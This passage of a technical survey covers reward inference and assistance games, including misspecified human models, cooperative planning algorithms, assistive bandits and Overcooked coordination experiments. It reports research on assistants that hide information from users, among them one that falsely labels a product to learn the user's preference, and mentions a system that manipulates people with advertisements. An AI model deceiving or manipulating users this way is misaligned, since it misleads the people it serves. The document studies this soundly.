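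These experiments support the optimistic view better than the theory does. Hong and colleagues also derived a limit on D for people who misjudge the transition probabilities, but it contains the factor 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. In the grid worlds, which had five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, this factor is 75,000, so the limit is far too loose to be useful. The experiments are weak in a different way, because the assistant had to infer only one unknown number in each.

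### Options the person never considered

The Boltzmann formula compares the chosen action with the alternatives, so inferring the reward also requires knowing which alternatives the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging. The shopper hasn't noticed that the shop also has a cheaper, larger packet with dull packaging. An assistant that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

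With the numbers from the coffee example, the assistant's belief that the shopper prefers the expensive packet would rise from 0.50 to 0.88. It should stay at 0.50, because a shopper who sees only one packet buys it whatever they prefer.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds with lava. They varied which paths the simulated person could choose and which the assistant assumed were available. Regret here is the reward lost compared with an assistant that knows the real options, so it can be negative.

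| The assistant's list of options | Did the person consider the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| leaves some out | yes | 0.04 |
| includes extra ones | yes | −0.04 |
| does both | yes | −0.001 |
| includes extra ones | no | 0.228 |
| does both | no | 2.059 |

Each row covers only 24 cases, and the results vary so much that the first three averages are indistinguishable from zero. The median regret was zero in every row. A few cases with very high regret account for the high average in the last row, where the largest regret was 24.7. These cases occur when the person's choice is the worst option on the assistant's list. In one, the person had only bad paths to choose from and took a long one through lava. Every other path on the assistant's list was shorter and crossed less lava, so the assistant inferred that the person preferred lava and longer paths, when the person actually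 wanted to avoid both.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of a long list. This makes the worst case less likely, but it isn't always safe, because the peanut mistake comes from a list that is too long. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the assistant also considered one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That extra path led to a regret of 0.666.

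### Biases that give the goal away

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. In their driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like to go fast, because that is the best plan either way. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed but stays in lane if they prefer to go slowly, so only the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals the preference.

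Chan and colleagues described biases as changes to the calculation a rational planner uses to value each state. A short-sighted person discounts later rewards too much. Someone with an illusion of control treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are, and an optimist overestimates the chance of good ones. Others give losses extra weight, or care only about the best moment of an experience rather than the total.

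They simulated these people in 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The assistant knew which bias the person had and how strong it was. It learned more from a biased person than from a rational one at some strength of every type of bias except the one based on prospect theory, which distorts gains and losses. When it observed 30 steps, it learned the most from a person with a certain degree of optimism.

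Random mistakes can help for the same reason. Someone who always takes the best action shows which action is best but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational person makes worse mistakes less often, so the rate of each mistake also shows how much worse it is than the best action. Chan and colleagues proved that this difference in information can be arbitrarily large.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the assistant treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had kept its prior. In the coffee example, this could happen if the person wants tea but wrongly remembers that it is on the left, where the coffee is. After the person takes two steps to the left, an assistant that assumes β = 1 lowers the probability that the person wants tea from 0.50 to 0.02. An assistant that knows about the false memory raises it to 0.98 on the same evidence.

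The assistant doesn't need to know a person's bias exactly. In the simulations, an assistant that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed random noise. However, all the people in this study were simulated. Chan and colleagues point out that real people have a mixture of biases, and that researchers have no independent record of people's true rewards to check an inference against.

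### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate looked for exact conditions instead of simulating particular biases. Assuming unlimited data, they asked which differences between the real person and the assumed model still lead to an acceptable reward. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order. Their analysis covers three models, including maximum causal entropy, a step-by-step version of the model that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes.

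| Assumed model | Best policies are right if | Whole ranking is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | the person is optimal and uses every best action | not guaranteed, except in trivial tasks |
| Boltzmann-rational | the person takes the best actions most often | the person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple condition | the model is right, apart from how much weight it gives to randomness |

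By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model can tolerate a fair amount of error about how people choose. Suppose a cook, out of habit, picks up the best of three knives 40% of the time and the others 35% and 25% of the time. These choices may not follow the Boltzmann formula, but the inferred reward still favours the best knife. If the cook picked up a worse knife most often, the inferred reward would favour that one. The best action therefore has to be the most common one. The forgetful cook fails this condition too, because their most common action with salted soup is to salt it again.

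The last column also shows that, with unlimited data, a wrong β only rescales the reward. With only a step or two of evidence, it can make the assistant badly overconfident, as in the coffee example. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats a wrong β as a rescaling of the reward, but finds that a person's mistake about the objective causes an error that more demonstrations don't remove. The learned reward then transfers to new environments only as well as the mistaken person's own reward does.

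All the conditions in the table require the assistant to have the right discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in either can have large effects. For example, a person with a discount factor of 0.90 behaves the same with or without the café loan, so an algorithm that learns from them may include the loan in the inferred reward. If the assistant then plans with a discount factor of 0.91, the repayment counts for 910 instead of 900, and the café looks worse by 10. If the person valued the stop at only 1 more than going straight home, the assistant avoids it. A bigger loan would distort the plan even more.

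Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, the greatest possible distance. They proved that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. They also proved that no continuous model can guarantee an accurate reward if the observed policy changes even slightly. This last result is less worrying, because the proof uses people who are almost indifferent between all their options.

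This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found that small errors in the discount factor and the transition probabilities did little harm. The two studies differ mostly in what the assistant has to infer. Skalse and Abate let the reward for every transition vary freely, which allows huge loans, whereas Hong and colleagues fixed everything except one number. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward fits the data best, and for not establishing whether log-concavity usually holds. But they note that their own negative results may not hold if the designer restricts the possible rewards. For example, if only one transition has a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. A designer who knows the form of the reward can therefore be more optimistic than one who gives the assistant a flexible neural network and no other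 guidance.

A good fit to the data is weak evidence that an inferred reward is the person's own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that, under the maximum entropy model, some reward can explain any policy that gives every action some probability. The paper's method selects one reward that fits, but if the person doesn't choose in the way the model assumes, that reward may not be theirs.

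### Why asking questions is not enough

An assistant that works beside a person can watch them, but it can also ask what they want, offer them a choice, or try something and see how they react. Asking which of two meals someone prefers makes the options explicit, which reduces the risk of a peanut mistake. Setting up a new situation, as He and Dragan's robot did for its designers, can help distinguish between rewards that looked the same in the old one.

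But an answer is also behaviour, and the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers every situation, including those in which someone asks the person a question. If the cook says "I didn't mean to salt it twice", all five explanations can account for the remark. The greedy explanation, for example, gives a reward for saying it. To learn anything from the answer, the assistant needs a model of how people with different goals would reply.

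Suppose a guest is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and the assistant assumes that guests name the drink they want 95% of the time. The guest sees the host already making tea and politely asks for tea, as they would have done whichever drink they wanted. The assistant's probability that the guest wants tea rises to 0.95. If it asks twice more, gets the same answer and treats the answers as independent, the odds reach 6,859 to 1, although the guest has revealed nothing about their preference. An assistant that understood the guest was being polite would stay at even odds and might offer coffee before anyone started making a drink.

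People's words and actions can also conflict, as when someone says they want to give up sugar and then buys biscuits. The assistant could trust what the person says in a calm moment over what they do when hungry. Many people would agree with this choice, but it is again a normative assumption.

Assistance games have this problem too. Calculating the assistant's best policy means treating the link between the human's goals and behaviour as known, whether the two parties agree on their policies beforehand or the designer supplies the human's. If the assumed link is wrong, the assistant computes the best response to someone who behaves differently from the person it is helping.

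The link between a person's behaviour and their reward may also change while they work with the assistant. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning from imperfect people assume a fixed policy, and studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning. A person with a new coffee machine may press the wrong button for a week and the right one afterwards, while wanting the same coffee throughout. The assistant can also change the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then takes their purchases as proof that they like the product.

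## 2017 to 2026: computing good strategies for both partners

An assistant with a correct model of the human must still work out what to do, which is hard in an assistance game even for very small tasks. The human's best action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how the human chooses actions. From 2017, researchers looked for ways to compute both partners' strategies together. They found exact methods for small games and later proved limits on what any fast method can achieve.

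### Two cooks and a billion plans

The 2016 reduction turns the game into a POMDP for an imaginary coordinator, who plans over the assistant's belief. A plan in this POMDP is a tree that gives an action to take now and a shorter plan for each thing the human might do next. The standard exact method, value iteration, starts with plans for the last step and builds longer plans from shorter ones, discarding any that are never the best choice.

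The number of trees grows quickly because each of the coordinator's actions includes the human's strategy for that step, with one move for every possible goal. The sandwich-or-soup game has 64 actions and therefore 64 plans for the last step. A two-step plan combines one of the 64 actions with a last-step plan for each of the human's four possible moves. That makes 64⁵ plans, or about a billion, before the algorithm discards any.

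Malik and colleagues realised that the algorithm can skip nearly all of them. Because it works backwards, it already knows how the assistant would respond to each human move. The human knows θ, so the algorithm can calculate what each move is worth to a human with that goal and keep only the best one. If the assistant takes action aᴿ and then follows the plan σ(aᴴ) after seeing the human do aᴴ, the value of the whole plan σ is

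V_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max over aᴴ of Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) V_σ(aᴴ)(s′, θ),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The algorithm now has to choose only among the assistant's four actions, which leaves 4⁵ = 1,024 two-step plans. Malik and colleagues proved that this shortcut never loses the best pair of policies.

The method also works when the human isn't perfectly rational. Replacing the maximum over the human's moves with an average weighted by the Boltzmann formula gives the assistant's best plan for someone who makes mistakes. Other models of human choice also work, as long as the probability of each move depends only on the values of the possible moves. Those values include the assistant's future responses, so the method still assumes that the human anticipates what the assistant will do.

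With two ingredients, the two methods took these times to find the assistant's best policy:

| Possible recipes | Standard value iteration | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With a third ingredient, the standard method found no solution in two hours, while the new method took five seconds. The same idea also speeds up approximate methods. With four recipes and four ingredients, a tree search using this idea reached an average value of 0.63 after 30,000 samples, compared with 0.43 for ordinary tree search.

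### What the human does differently

Malik and colleagues could solve larger games, so they could compare the solutions with plain IRL. A sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, and the soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In both solutions the assistant starts with meat. The IRL human acts as if alone, so they may start with any of the three ingredients for soup, and with either meat or bread for a sandwich. If the human starts with bread, the assistant's probability that they want a sandwich rises only from 0.5 to 0.6.

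In the best solution to the game, a human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing would waste time if the human were cooking alone, but here the assistant can infer from it which dish to make. The pair made the right dish every time with this solution, but failed up to half the time with IRL. Preparing bread could also have signaled a sandwich if both players had expected it to.

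The gain could come from the human teaching or from the assistant expecting to be taught. Malik and colleagues tested different pairings of human and assistant in a game with four recipes. Averaged over four kinds of assistant, the pair succeeded 94% of the time when a rational human taught and 70% when a rational human acted as if alone. With Boltzmann-rational humans, the figures were 91% and 41%. The assistant's expectations mattered less. An assistant trained to expect a rational human acting alone still succeeded every time with a rational human who taught.

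Real people may not teach in this way. In a pilot study, 12 participants, mostly from technical backgrounds, cooked with two virtual assistants, one trained on the game and one on IRL. Ten of the 12 preferred the game-trained assistant, but it did clearly better only with five recipes, the largest number tested. Many said they had behaved similarly with both, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. This is encouraging, but the experimenters had told participants which assistant was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was only an "observer", which may have affected their behaviour and ratings.

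### Reading an action as a message

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had already described this kind of solution using ideas from the psychology of teaching. A pedagogic human considers what the assistant will learn from each action, and a pragmatic assistant interprets the action with that in mind. In principle this leads to an endless regress, in which the human thinks about what the assistant thinks about what the human thinks. Fisac and colleagues avoided it by looking for a fixed point, a pair of rules that agree with each other:

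P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)),

b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ) b(θ).

The first rule is the Boltzmann formula, but Q now depends on the assistant's belief b as well as the state. The second is Bayes' rule. They have to be solved together because Q includes the effect of the new belief b′ on the assistant's later actions, and b′ depends on the probabilities that Q determines. The algorithm solves them one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the task.

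In one example, the human wants soup, but the assistant believes the dish is salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The salad also needs spinach, and for the soup the assistant has to purée the tomatoes. On the second turn, the human waits. A pragmatic assistant reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so the dish must be soup. An assistant using ordinary IRL assumes that the human acts as if the assistant already knew the dish. The human might then be leaving the spinach to the assistant, so waiting doesn't correct the assistant's belief. The human does the same thing in both cases, but only the pragmatic assistant makes the soup. Unlike in the four-recipe test, the difference comes entirely from how the assistant interprets the human's behavior.

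Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the pair would succeed with four equally likely recipes:

| Human's rationality | Ordinary IRL | Pragmatic-pedagogic solution |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Interpreting actions as messages hardly helps at β = 1, because a human who acts that erratically can't send a clear message. The calculation assumes that the human can work out the assistant's belief, sees the assistant's action before choosing their own, and behaves exactly as the model predicts.

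There can also be more than one fixed point, just as either code about lava would have worked in Hadfield-Menell's example. People usually settle on the most obvious convention, and Fisac and colleagues thought assistants would need to do the same, but their equations don't include a way to do this.

### Helping someone who is still finding out what they like

All these solutions assume that the human knows θ from the start, but people often don't know whether they will like something until they try it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this case using a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts. In the paper's version, the human suggests an arm, the assistant pulls that arm or a different one, and the human sees the reward. The assistant sees only the suggestions and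 which arms it pulled.

If the human already knows which arm is best and only occasionally suggests another, the assistant can pull whichever arm the human suggests most often. Its total expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail badly with a human who is still learning which arm is best. If the human tries a new arm, has bad luck and goes back to suggesting the familiar one, the assistant keeps pulling the familiar arm, and the human never finds out that the new one was better.

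Chan and colleagues proved that the assistant can avoid this trap if the human suggests the arm with the highest average reward so far more often than any other arm. The assistant occasionally pulls each arm regardless of the suggestion, less often over time, and otherwise follows the human's most frequent suggestion. The human then gets enough experience of every arm, and the average regret per round falls to zero.

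Finding the best policy for a game of limited length is harder, because the hidden information includes what the human has learned so far as well as the true payouts. Chan and colleagues used PPO to train a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, instead of tracking this hidden information explicitly. At each step the network receives the last arm pulled and the human's new suggestion, and it outputs a probability for each arm. The training program generated the payouts, so it could use the rewards to improve the network, but the network never received the rewards as input. For each type of human, training took about 500,000 simulated games, each with four arms and 50 rounds.

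The table shows how much the assistant changed the total reward in a game, compared with the human playing alone:

| How the simulated human learns | Assistant trained for this learner | Assistant trained for a human who already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, with random choices now and then | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
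| Favours arms that might turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the theoretical optimum | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Treating a learner as an expert was worse than not helping in four of the five cases. Assuming the wrong kind of learning could also do harm. The human in the first row gained only when the assistant had trained for exactly that learner. The loss in the last row with the right model reflects imperfect training, since the assistant could have matched the result without help by copying every suggestion.

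The human who stays after a win and switches after a loss plays poorly alone, because they abandon a good arm after a single loss. But each of their suggestions reveals whether the last pull paid, so the assistant in effect sees every reward and can play as well as any learner could. With help, this human's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted player. Someone who learns well alone is therefore not always the easiest to help. Across the learners tested, those whose early choices revealed more about the best arm tended to have less regret when assisted (a correlation of −0.82).

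In another version, the assistant goes first and decides whether to pull an arm itself or let the human choose. The trained assistant first tried all the arms so that the human could gain experience, then observed the human's choices, and finally took over and pulled the arm that seemed best. The humans in these experiments were simple programs, and nothing in the world changed from one round to the next except what the human knew. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extended the model to people who avoid risk, but made the rewards observable.

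### When a helpful assistant hides information

In the games so far, the human and the assistant see the same world and differ only in what they know about the reward. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) lets each of them see things that the other doesn't. The coordinator's shortcut then no longer applies in general, and finding the best pair of policies is again as hard as planning for any two-member team. Emmons and colleagues therefore studied what optimal assistants would do rather than how to compute their policies, and asked in particular whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever hide information.

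They say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given the human more information. In their main example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. Some versions won't work with the rest of the system, and only the assistant knows which. If the assistant can't send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that any version the user picks will work.

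Each removal hides the fact that the version was available. But a user who knows the assistant's policy learns something more useful from the shorter list, that everything on it is compatible. Emmons and colleagues proved that this holds generally. In some games, every optimal assistant must take individual actions that hide information. But there is always an optimal pair in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere with what the human can learn, once the human takes into account how the assistant decides what to show. The assistant doesn't need to interfere even in a single action if it has no private information, or if it can tell the human everything it knows without giving up any reward.

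The paper calls this interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still assign accurate probabilities to the state of the world, though with less certainty than they could have had. The distinction depends heavily on that knowledge. A user who doesn't know the list is filtered will falsely believe that the missing versions don't exist, although in this example they still choose well.

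In a second, more troubling example, a user is choosing between two computers for a job, and both have ordinary processors. The user cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips and only a little about the brand of processor. The assistant will later have to choose between the two types on the user's behalf, so it falsely labels one computer as the graphics type and watches which one the user picks. The user may lose a little on this job, but the assistant learns the preference that matters for later ones. Here the policy as a whole interferes, because the user simply picks the better-looking option. The assistant would not need to interfere if the user could state the preference directly, or if the two had agreed on a code in which the choice between two ordinary computers conveys that preference.

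Human error can provide another reason to hide information. Suppose one of two command options is better by either 1 or 7 points, which are equally likely, and the assistant can show the exact values or only which option is better. With the short version, the user knows only that the expected difference is 4. At β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives an average reward of 3.93 with the short version and 3.86 with the full one, because the user often errs when they know that only 1 point is at stake. The effect is small and depends on the person. At β = 0.1, the full version is better, with an average of 2.60 compared with 2.39. The effect also depends on the Boltzmann formula, since someone who always followed a clear recommendation would do equally well with either version.

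Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper choosing among five products, where the shopper knows one half of each product's value and the assistant may know the other half. Hiding a product steers the shopper away from a poor choice but also discards what the shopper knew about that product. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average reward. The more it knew, the more products it should hide, up to a point. When the shopper chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide all but one product.

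### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The methods for small games compute both policies before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead let the two players learn over T rounds. In each round the human sees a goal θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They measure success by assistance regret,

α · max over (πᴴ, πᴿ) of Σₜ rₜ(πᴴ, πᴿ) − Σₜ rₜ,

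where the first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds and the second is what the players actually earned. Setting α below 1 asks them to match only that fraction of the ideal. Their algorithms achieve α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, with an average regret per round that shrinks towards zero.

The number comes from the old problem of choosing k sets that together cover as many items as possible. A new set adds less when the chosen ones already cover most items, and for problems with such diminishing returns, fast algorithms can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best result. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction for the covering problem unless P = NP. Choosing an assistant's policy also has diminishing returns. The policy fixes a response to each human action, and the human picks the action whose response best serves their goal, so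 a new response adds less when the existing ones already serve most goals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that a learning algorithm with a better guarantee for assistance games would also beat 1 − 1/e on the covering problem. Their limit therefore holds unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists think this is false.

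The limit applies to the hardest games, so a particular game may allow much better results. The positive result requires that the assistant see the reward after each round, which the 2016 definition rules out. It also requires that the goals not change in response to what the players do, though they may change from round to round. If the goals can depend on the players' actions, the players may lose a fixed amount per round forever. In an example with three goals and two human actions, this loss is at least one sixth of a point per round.

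The human's algorithm also has to plan for both players, and it rarely changes its plan. The assistant only needs to learn a good response to each human action and adapt when the plan changes. Without any prior agreement between the two, halving the average regret takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. If they share a codebook that lets the human announce each new plan through a series of actions, it takes about four times as many.

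In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) give the assistant less information. It sees only the human's actions, not the value or slope of the human's objective, and it doesn't try to reconstruct that objective. They proved that repeated interaction still leads to optimal policies if the cost function that both players want to minimise meets two conditions. Its slope must not change too abruptly, and it must be steep wherever the cost is well above the minimum, so that the players can't get stuck in a flat region. Both conditions are common in optimisation theory, but a task with several separate good solutions, such as making soup or salad, can easily violate the second. The researchers tested the method with people and with a reinforcement learning agent that balances a pole on a cart. Because the assistant never infers a reward, it doesn't have to choose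 among the many rewards that fit the same behaviour, but it also has no reward function to use in a new task.

### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac looked for games in which the assistant doesn't need long-range planning. Their method starts with a human who acts alone and an assistant that uses IRL to interpret this human's actions. It then computes how a human would act if they anticipated that assistant, and finally how an assistant should respond to a human who acts that way.

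In their block-building task, two blocks already stand in a tower. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. A human who wants the wide shape must start at the side, but a human who wants the tall shape can place either block first. The IRL assistant is slightly more likely to add the right block next if the human who wants the tall shape starts on top, so a human who anticipates this starts there. A first block at the side then always indicates the wide shape, and the assistant can infer the goal after one move.

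The answer is exactly optimal for the whole game if each goal has its own signalling actions, which no human with another goal would choose, and if using them doesn't leave the human worse off. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such games action-separable. Their algorithm checks both conditions and reports failure if either doesn't hold. Once it has the values for a fully informed team, its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions of each player.

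The proof also assumes a perfectly rational human. The preference that creates the signal exists only because the IRL assistant in the calculation sometimes makes mistakes, and it can be tiny. If that assistant initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2 and has a rationality of 1, starting on top is worth 0.44 more to a human who wants the tall shape. With a rationality of 10, the advantage is only about 0.0025, too small for a real person to notice.

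Someone who ignores the signal can also be worse off with the pragmatic assistant. Suppose people want the wide shape 20% of the time, and those who want the tall one start at the side or on top at random. An IRL assistant builds the tall shape every time and is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic assistant takes every block at the side as a request for the wide shape, so it is right only 60% of the time. If people use the signal, the pragmatic assistant is always right. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have criticised pragmatic assistants for relying on people to teach, but reply that such an assistant gives people more control whether or not the model is accurate. A person who gets the wrong shape from it can start on top next time, whereas nobody can get the IRL assistant to build the wide shape.

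## 2019: training assistants with models of how people really act

An exact solution to an assistance game assumes a formula for the human's choices, and it may work poorly if real people don't follow that formula. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) instead used recordings of people playing a cooking game to train a neural network to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to train an assistant to work with that network.

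Both players in this study know the goal, which is to serve as much soup as possible. The assistant has no θ to infer and the human has nothing to teach, so the only unknown is how the human will act. In a full assistance game, a poor score could mean that the assistant misjudged what the person wants or what they would do next. Here it can misjudge only what they will do, so the experiment measures how much a human model helps by itself. Later work in Minecraft introduced assistants that also had to infer the goal.

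### When a partner's mistake costs both players

By 2019, programs that had practised only against other programs had done well against human experts at Go, StarCraft and other games. Carroll and colleagues argue that this worked because the games were competitive. They illustrate the point with two tiny games in which the AI moves left or right, and then the human chooses left or right.

| Game | AI's planned move | What the AI expects | What it gets if the human errs |
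|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive: the human wants the AI to score low | right | 3 | 7 |
| Cooperative: both receive the same reward | left | 8 | 1 |

A mistake by the human can only help the AI in the competitive game, because the AI plans for the strongest reply. In the cooperative game, the AI plans for the best joint result, and the human's mistake gives both players the lowest payoff in the game.

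Suppose the AI could instead move right in the cooperative game and be sure of a payoff of 5. If the human errs with probability e, moving left is worth 8 − 7e on average, which is more than 5 only if e is below 3/7 (about 43%). So the AI needs some estimate of how the human behaves to choose well.

Programs that train together can also settle on signals that no person would understand. In the card game Hanabi, where players give each other hints, trained agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

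### Five kitchens and an imitation human

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns 20 points, and a game lasts 400 timesteps. At each timestep a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

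Even this simple task needs coordination. In one example, a soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. The human is better placed to add the onion and the assistant to serve the soup, but the human is already going for a dish. An assistant that assumes the human plays optimally expects them to get the onion, so it goes for a dish too and neither of them gets the onion.

The usual way to train for such a game is self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. Carroll and colleagues did this with PPO. They also tried population-based training, in which three networks practised with one another. The training program periodically replaced the worst network with a copy of the best one and slightly altered its training settings. Neither method uses information about people.

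The human model was a network trained by behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as prediction. Given a description of the kitchen, the network learned to predict the action a person took there. It didn't learn why the person took that action, and it could fail in situations missing from the recordings.

The recordings came from pairs of online workers. After discarding incomplete games and very poor ones, Carroll and colleagues had about 16 games per layout, each around 1,200 timesteps long. They split the games in half and trained a clone on each half. One clone was the assistant's training partner, and the other, the "proxy human", stood in for a real person in the tests. The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other forever, so a clone that had stayed in the same place for three timesteps took a random action.

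To train the assistant, Carroll and colleagues made the clone part of the environment, as in the earlier reduction for a human with a fixed policy. Because the goal is known, the result is an ordinary MDP, and PPO can learn an approximate best response to the clone. In most layouts, though, an assistant that trained with a competent clone from the start let the clone earn all the reward and never learned to cook. They therefore began with self-play and then phased in the clone. In the one layout where neither cook can make soup alone, they used the clone from the start.

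### Scores with the proxy and with people

With the proxy human, the assistants trained by self-play or in a population scored far lower than they did with partners trained the same way. They had trouble even matching a clone used directly as the assistant. The assistant trained with a clone did better than both, though it usually scored lower than one trained with the proxy itself. The proxy's mistakes limit the score any assistant can reach with it, so the assistant trained with the proxy is a useful comparison.

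The proxy test favored the clone-trained assistant, because the training clone and the proxy were made with the same algorithm from the same kind of data. Carroll and colleagues then paired each of 60 people with one type of assistant. The clone-trained assistant beat the other two in three of the five layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the rest. The overall difference was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation.

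| Layout | Main difficulty | The clone as a human model | Clone-trained assistant with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | the cooks get in each other's way | good | better than both rivals, and than two people together |
| Asymmetric Advantages | each cook is closer to different equipment | good | the same from one starting position; from the other, it left most of the hard work to its partner |
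| Coordination Ring | the cooks must go round a narrow loop without colliding | good | better than both rivals, and than two people together |
| Forced Coordination | neither cook can make soup alone | very poor | weaker |
| Counter Circuit | passing onions over a counter beats carrying them round | very poor | weaker |

The pattern suggests that the benefit depends on the quality of the human model, although Carroll and colleagues present this explanation as speculation. The result was also sensitive to which games they included. They removed 41, including many in which people seemed to be testing the assistant by ignoring the soup and getting in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

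The assistants' behaviour helps to explain the scores. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play assistant used only the top pot and waited there for the human, who might be filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, it acted as if everyone would travel in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The clone-trained assistant used both pots and often followed the human's choice of route. But people learned to adapt to the self-play assistant's habits, which the proxy couldn't do, and this probably narrowed the gap in the human study.

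Carroll and colleagues also tested a planning algorithm, which they could run in only two layouts, and the results showed the risk of using a poor human model. When the algorithm planned for two perfect cooks, it did very well with itself but badly with the proxy, partly because the plan assumed the proxy would move faster than it did. It did much better when it used the exact proxy as its human model. But when it planned for the training clone and then worked with the proxy, the two often got stuck in a loop and earned little or nothing for the rest of the game. This failure was partly artificial, because the researchers had removed all randomness from the clones to make planning feasible. Still, the difference between two clones that had learned from the same kind of games was enough to make the plan fail.

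Another explanation is possible, though Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so an assistant that trains with it sees a wider range of situations. The assistant may have benefited from this variety rather than from the clone's resemblance to people. They suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchen layouts to see whether self-play would then work better.

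### Variety without human data

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested a different source of variety. Their method, fictitious co-play, trains 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents start from different random settings, so they may settle on different conventions, such as which way to go round a loop. The method keeps three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. It then trains the assistant to work with all 96 versions. These partners no longer learn, so the assistant has to adapt to them.

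Researchers call the aim zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner without any practice together. The less skilled versions turned out to be essential. The table gives the average number of soups per game in simulation, over five layouts:

| Test partner | Assistant trained with all three versions | Assistant trained with fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
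| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with different assistants. The new assistant delivered more soups than one trained with a human clone, and people preferred it, though the preference was barely significant (p = 0.047). The clone-trained assistant beat the self-play one, which supports the earlier finding. People stood still much of the time, which fully trained self-play agents rarely encounter in a partner.

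This is good evidence that an assistant can learn to work with people without recordings of them. It is weaker evidence that recordings are useless, because the rival assistant's training relied on so few. Strouse and colleagues collected only five games per layout, about a third as much data as Carroll and colleagues, and used half of those games to train the rival's partner. Their own method required a lot of computation, since each agent trained for a billion timesteps.

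### Partners who prefer tomatoes

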